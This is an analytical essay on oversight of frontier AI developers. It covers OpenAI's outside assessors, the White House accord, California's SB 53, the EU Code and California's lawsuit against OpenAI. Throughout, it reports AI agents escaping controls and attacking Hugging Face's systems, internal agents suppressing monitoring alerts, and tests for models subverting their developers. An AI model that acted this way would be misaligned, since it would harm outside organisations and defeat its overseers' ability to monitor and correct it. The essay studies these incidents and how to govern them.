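| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | One report under its own editorial control, with redactions and nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
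| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs, and improve how models behave | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Will publish some findings, but writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire's work is research help, meant mainly for the people whose models it studies and intended to make those models better. thezvi thinks the work looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI may well learn more from Goodfire than from the other three, but a company that helps fix a model is badly placed to tell the public whether the model is safe.

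The other three assessments are closer to assurance, because in each an outsider tests something OpenAI relies on and can report that it doesn't hold up. Apollo's, the clearest example, will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

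Clean records are good evidence that models did not attempt subversion only if Apollo also finds that OpenAI's detection works. Suppose that models had attempted subversion five times during internal use. If OpenAI's monitors detect half of all attempts, there is only a 3% chance that the records would show none. If they detect one in ten, the chance is 59%.

The most worrying restriction is in Transluce's agreement with OpenAI. Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about it. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce finds similar behavior in the internal model, its full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can delay a release, but the public won't see that finding. Transluce can, however, report what access it asked for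 and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment and can take disputes to the same committee.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. Apollo, METR and Transluce may find out whether some safeguards are good enough, but nobody is assigned to check whether the Safety Advisory Group saw a report before a release, or whether staff paused a test within the 30 minutes OpenAI now allows. Those questions are easier than Apollo's, and a reviewer with access to dated records could probably answer them within weeks.

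### Whom the assessors may talk to

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its own access isn't comparable. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who says that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI approves the people Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI has to be involved before they have a substantive conversation.

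Apollo also can't publish what an employee says in a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and how this limits its conclusions.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for some of these limits. An employee can be wrong, and a false claim in an independent report would be hard to take back. Slack contains trade secrets, private matters and details that would help an attacker. OpenAI told the American broadcaster NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to more people, and one of its managers said they were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive research tools.

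But the limits are tightest on the kinds of evidence that were most useful this summer. An assessor could have connected the separate warnings before the Hugging Face attack by reading staff messages or talking to someone OpenAI hadn't thought to list. The New York Times, which had seen company emails, reported in September that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the attack. It would be odd if a newspaper could learn more about OpenAI's safety practices than the company's embedded assessors can.

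Employees may well also decide to say nothing to Apollo for fear of being dismissed, whether or not past dismissals were fair. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. All three criticised the new arrangements and argued that they make it easy for the company to hide things. The researchers have a grievance, but they also know what an outsider would need to see.

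Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI makes the final decision on much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The article also notes that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. METR had wanted to survey misbehaviour broadly, including in internal incidents, and had argued that outside investigators should ideally have the same access to code as an employee studying similar questions.

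Outside reviewers' time matters as much as their access. In METR's summer investigation, three people had six days on site to review more than 70,000 messages and files. If they had split the items and done nothing but read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each. They had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. They still reached a different conclusion from OpenAI about why the agents under investigation attacked, which is a good reason to want outside investigators. The new assessments last much longer, which may be their biggest improvement.

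Anthropic made its pledge first, but its progress is less clear. METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with the company on 22 September, but model testing is an older kind of outside work. To keep the pledge, Anthropic would need to let outsiders stay at the company, look around and talk to whomever they like. OpenAI's critics have usefully listed what to check when it publishes its terms: how long the assessors stay, who approves the staff they meet, whether they can read internal messages, and what they may publish about unreleased models.

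### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement with President Trump on 29 September 2026, between the pledges and OpenAI's announcement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". OpenAI calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

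The accord's internal-control clauses call for each company to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and to give the people who oversee this enough power to stop models from hacking into systems. Other clauses call for third-party assessments and an independent board committee that reviews internal reports on how the controls are working. This arrangement resembles the three lines model.

Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start. The assessment requirements are also broad. Without common criteria, two companies could each report a successful assessment after checking completely different things.

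OpenAI's November agreements are one sign of progress. The company says they support its commitments under the accord, which include independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro. This is plausible for the agreements with Apollo, METR and Transluce, which will all examine tests or monitoring that OpenAI relies on. OpenAI's board already had a safety committee. But thezvi noticed that OpenAI cited the accord and not Altman's earlier, much more demanding promise, and a company with two promises will be tempted to measure itself against the easier one.

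The accord may matter more for companies that had done less. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that Meta establish ways to audit its safety framework. Two months later Meta signed the accord, which calls for outside assessments. The accord will have achieved something at Meta if the company publicly names an assessor and publishes the scope of the work.

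### Scorecards from public documents

The Future of Life Institute's index compares developers with one another, largely from what they publish and what they tell the institute, so no company has to give reviewers internal access. In the 2025 survey, for example, the institute asked companies whether they had commissioned outside tests of a model before release. Companies that answered yes named the testers and the risks they had examined. OpenAI listed the American and British government AI institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. A reader can confirm some of this, because the testers often publish their own reports, but can't easily tell how thorough the tests were.

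The index can show whether a promise has become weaker, because an outsider can compare two versions of a framework as well as an insider can. In the summer edition, the Future of Life Institute called for a reversal of "backsliding on pause commitments". It also asked Meta to make its thresholds measurable, and anyone who reads the text can see that they aren't. Comparing companies also puts some pressure on the ones that publish least.

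Conduct is much harder to grade this way. The institute praised Z.ai for being more transparent than other Chinese developers, but a company can be open about weak safeguards. Meta got reasonable scores for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, but the institute warned that Meta was undermining the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute could include this warning only because Meta's conduct had become public.

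Anthropic's contractor problem shows how much a scorecard's graders can miss. The index came out in July 2026, after the eleven months without filters but before Anthropic disclosed the gap in August. Unless the company had told the institute privately, anyone grading its safeguards for the summer edition would have relied on a description that had been wrong for most of the previous year.

Scores based only on published documents can favor the developer that follows fewer safety practices. Suppose one developer publishes ten practices and follows four, while another publishes five and follows them all. A grader who sees only the documents will rank the first developer higher. If the second then admits to a lapse, it may fall further behind, although its admission gives outsiders more reliable information than the first developer's list does.

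A scorecard could reduce this problem by separately marking what a company has promised, what it says it has done and what an independent party has confirmed. Most companies would probably have many blanks in the last column at first. Readers would at least know from a blank that nobody outside the company had checked, and the company could fill it by giving a reviewer access.

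## What does the law add to a company's own framework?

A bad scorecard can embarrass a developer, but only a government can fine it for breaking its safety framework. California gained that power through SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies still write their own frameworks, but the law requires the largest ones to follow them.

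### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach that threshold. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

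A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. Several concern the model, such as the thresholds for dangerous abilities, the safeguards that follow from them, and the security of unreleased weights. Others concern the organisation. The company must describe how it reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally, how it uses outside assessors, how it responds to incidents, and how its internal governance ensures that staff carry all this out. The framework must also cover the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around the company's oversight.

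The framework only has to address catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. This threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the single-incident requirement excludes some large harms. If a model acting alone stole $20 million from each of 100 companies, it would cause $2 billion of damage, but a court might treat each theft as a separate incident that is too small to qualify.

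Before or at each release, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses.

The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Anthropic's February Risk Report was wrong about the safeguards because it did not account for the contractors' unfiltered traffic, but apparently nobody meant to deceive. Without an exception for honest mistakes, a company would have good reason to publish less.

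A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for the fine. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework, but the company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic's own policy sets a stricter deadline, requiring publication by the day a change takes effect.

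### Can a company comply by promising little?

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thinks the law requires very little of developers. He says they need to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

Suppose one developer writes that it will withhold a model if novices who use it do ten percentage points better on a practice task than novices who don't. Another writes that its experts will weigh all the evidence. Both have described how they approach thresholds, as the statute requires. An auditor with the test results could show that the first developer broke its commitment but would struggle to show that the second had. If both are equally careful in practice, the first has taken on more legal risk by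 being clearer.

The statute offers some protection against this. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and a statement of good intentions arguably doesn't meet that definition. Failing to publish a compliant document is also a violation, so the Attorney General could sue over a framework that is too vague. But nobody has established how much detail the law requires. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that lawmakers removed the Attorney General's power to write rules from the final bill. Instead, the Department of Technology makes recommendations to the Legislature about which models and companies the law should cover. A judge may therefore be the first to rule on how detailed a framework must be.

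The list of ten subjects is more useful for exposing omissions. If Nathan Calvin is right that Anthropic's framework for regulators doesn't bind the company on internal deployment, the Attorney General could ask whether the framework properly describes how Anthropic manages that risk. OpenAI's legal framework covers internal use, but OpenAI applies its risk process to internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight, and the company decides which cases count.

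*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November, defends the basic design of SB 53. It argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, which could lock in bad policy, but that waiting is also dangerous. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose evidence, so that the government can check their claims and write better laws later. The report lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law.

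This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. It gives no agency a routine right to inspect a developer, test its models or read its logs. The Office of Emergency Services reads reports that the companies write. The Attorney General can subpoena documents, but usually needs a reason to suspect something first. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California must build up its capacity for evaluation. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

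### Which incidents the state hears about

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports.

The deadlines are reasonable, but few incidents qualify. Three of the four kinds require a death, an injury, or harm from an actual catastrophe. The fourth occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but it counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

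As far as anyone knows, OpenAI's agents injured no one and did less than $1 billion of damage in their two-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face. A lawyer could argue that the attack was an incident of the fourth kind, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls during a test of hacking, not deception. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the agents weren't trying to deceive the company. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 didn't cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks this was a mistake.

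California could fix this by requiring reports of near misses too, such as any case in which a model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission. OpenAI proposed something similar in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company, which had earlier opposed SB 53, now wanted the law to require monitoring of models for serious incidents of this kind during training and testing.

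The public will learn little from the reports the state does get. They are exempt from California's public records law, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. Secrecy should make companies more willing to give details. But there are so few large developers that the summary may have to leave out most of the informative details to hide which companies were involved.

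### Protection for employees

The whistleblower rules partly make up for the lack of inspectors. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Its contracts can't forbid such reports either. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true, but is protected even if it turns out to be wrong.

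Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made a report every month on the investigation, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from any officer or director it accuses.

The California Legislature has made retaliation easier for employees to prove in court. An employee who sues has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can ask a judge for a temporary order before the trial, and the company may have to pay her lawyers if she wins.

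These protections apply only to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on Anthropic's safeguards team would probably qualify, but the contractors who used Anthropic's models without filters probably would not, because they weren't Anthropic employees. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53, but it doesn't give them the anonymous channel or monthly updates.

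### The European Union

In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still satisfy the Act in some other way. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

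That chapter requires signatories to assess, at least once a year, both whether their framework's measures are adequate and whether staff have followed it. They must record any lapses and the reasons for them. SB 53 also requires a yearly review of the framework but doesn't specify what the reviewer should look for.

Commitment 8 of the Code requires a signatory to assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and giving assurance that the process works. The assurance goes to the board or another independent body, and the Code suggests that a head of internal audit provide it, with outside help where appropriate. This structure is close to the three lines model. SB 53 requires only a description of "internal governance practices", and a company could meet that requirement without any audit function.

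The Commission also sees more than the public does, because signatories give it their frameworks without redactions. OpenAI describes its published text as a summary of a longer European document. The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days for some other harms. A serious cybersecurity breach, the closest match for the Hugging Face attack, has a five-day deadline. It is less clear how far these duties extend to a research model that its developer never puts on the European market.

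Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

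The Commission's power to evaluate matters more than the size of the fine, because it lets someone outside the company question whether the company's safeguards are adequate. But the Commission has had this power for only a few months, and it needs enough skilled staff to use it well.

In an August 2025 letter, before SB 53 passed, OpenAI (2025) encouraged California to treat a developer as compliant once it signed the European Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The Legislature adopted a much narrower version. The state may let developers meet a federal rule in place of California's, but only for incident reports and only if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. The developer must then comply with the federal rule, and breaking it counts as breaking SB 53. This was the better choice because signing a code or agreement is not evidence that a developer has done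 what it requires.

### New York, Illinois and the auditors

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and colleagues. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as combining transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Of the three, only Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028.

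| Law | Main duty | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents | The Attorney General, with the Office of Emergency Services reading incident reports | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, with the Code as one way to comply | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
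| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework, follow it and report incidents within 72 hours | A new state office, with the Attorney General bringing cases | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo a yearly independent audit | An independent auditor | Unconfirmed | Audits from 2028 |

The Illinois audits could help other states. If a company uses the same framework in Illinois and California, California can fine it for a breach that an Illinois auditor finds. But the added risk of a fine gives the company more reason to look for a lenient auditor. Whether the Illinois audits work may depend on how closely their terms match those that made auditors more honest in Gujarat.

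Two California bills from 2025 dealt with the supply of auditors. An early version of one, SB 813, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have given a developer some protection in court if its model injured someone or damaged property. That protection would have created strong demand for reviews. But certifiers would also have had a reason to compete by being lenient, so the state would have needed to identify the lenient ones and withdraw their approval.

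AB 1405 was a more modest bill. Its early text proposed rules to protect AI auditors' independence and a public register of auditors, through which people could also report misconduct. A register makes it harder for a bad auditor to start again with new clients. But the bill covered audits that state law requires, and SB 53 requires none. The register would therefore do little for frontier safety until California also had an audit rule like the one in Illinois.

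### A dispute over one sentence

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had placed at the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards against a misaligned model at that level, that the company didn't appear to have them in place, and that the company had therefore broken the law.

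OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work by itself over long periods, and that this one couldn't. It said that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point and that it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure the model's autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Calvin, who had read the documents, didn't find them ambiguous.

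This dispute shows how an unclear rule can protect the company that wrote it. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met that interpretation, and it published the clarification only when it released the model. The interpretation may still have been honest, since people often know what they meant by a sentence they wrote. But if a developer can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on release day, the duty to comply adds little. A regulator could require developers to publish such clarifications before they have the test results, or it could interpret any real ambiguity against the company, as courts often do with the party that drafted an unclear contract term.

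The Attorney General's office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no outcome has become public. OpenAI later published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it names as its framework under SB 53. A similar complaint today would have to start with that document instead of the Preparedness Framework.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two statutes on its first page, the Unfair Competition Law and the law on public nuisances, but not SB 53.

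The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful" business practice, which can include violations of other laws. But the penalties it is seeking suggest that it isn't relying on SB 53. IBTimes UK reports that the state is requesting $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which is the Unfair Competition Law's figure and far below SB 53's $1 million.

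The case does rely on broken promises in a looser sense. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public of robust monitoring and secure test environments while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If proven, those breaches would show that the assurances were misleading. The nuisance claim doesn't require a promise. The state argues that unsafe testing threatens a considerable number of people and that the danger outweighs the social value of testing that way. California's courts have accepted nuisance claims over dangerous products before, including one against companies that had promoted lead paint.

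Bonta likely chose these laws partly for their remedies. SB 53 provides only a fine when a company violates its framework, but Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 allows this because the Legislature specified that the new duties add to a company's existing ones.

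The penalties are hard to predict. OpenAI reported about 80 losses of control. If a court treated each one as a violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total about $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer who relied on a misleading statement.

The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Bonta's office subpoenaed the company in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, or in October, according to IBTimes UK. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. He cited its technical and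 independent reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He objected that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI, but said the company would keep working with Bonta's office.

No court has ruled on these allegations. If the case goes to trial, the state will probably get to question OpenAI's staff under oath and read internal messages that even the company's embedded assessors can't see.

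### More careful, or more careful about what they promise?

People who want AI developers to face more legal liability point out that developers don't pay for most of the harm they might do. The California Attorney General's Office makes this point in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announces a lawsuit and argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm, whatever their own policies promised. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the 2025 bill also lost its liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

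The opposing worry is that liability leads companies to promise less. Suppose a company's framework promises a test that would delay a model at a cost of $5 million, and that the state catches 30% of broken promises and fines the company $1 million for each one it catches. Skipping the test then costs $300,000 on average, while deleting the promise before the next model costs almost nothing. If the state raises the fine to $100 million, skipping the test costs $30 million on average, so a company that still has the promise will run the test. But deleting the promise still costs almost nothing, and the company now has a much stronger reason to do so.

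Higher fines therefore can't solve the problem unless something also deters companies from deleting their promises. SB 53 deters them slightly by requiring a published justification. A legal minimum would do more, because a company can't delete a rule that the state wrote.

Liability for actual harm works differently, because it can give a company a reason to take precautions its framework doesn't mention. Suppose a $10 million monitoring system would cut the chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage from 2% to 0.5%. If the company had to pay for all the damage, the system would reduce its expected payout by $15 million, so it would buy the system whether or not its framework mentioned one. If it expected to pay only a tenth of the damage, the reduction would be $1.5 million and it wouldn't buy it. Developers probably expect to pay much less than the full amount, because courts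 are slow, causes are hard to prove, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt the company before it paid.

This kind of liability can also discourage openness. The complaint against OpenAI draws on the company's own admissions, including its count of cases of lost control and a report last month that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A lawyer at another developer might reasonably conclude that it is safer not to count such cases. SB 53 addresses this problem well by requiring confidential incident reports, but only for the few incidents that qualify.

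The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI wrote its legal framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and, like Anthropic, kept its more ambitious practices in a separate document. Critics of liability would predict roughly this. But neither company dropped its voluntary framework, and OpenAI asked for a stricter law after its own failure. A law that applies to every developer would also burden OpenAI less than a promise it alone has to keep.

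California may soon change the incentives again. On 18 November, two days after the lawsuit, the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). Researchers could help settle the dispute by counting the specific, checkable promises in each developer's documents before and after January 2026, and comparing large developers with those whose revenue is below $500 million. If the large developers cut more promises than the small ones, the law is probably part of the reason.
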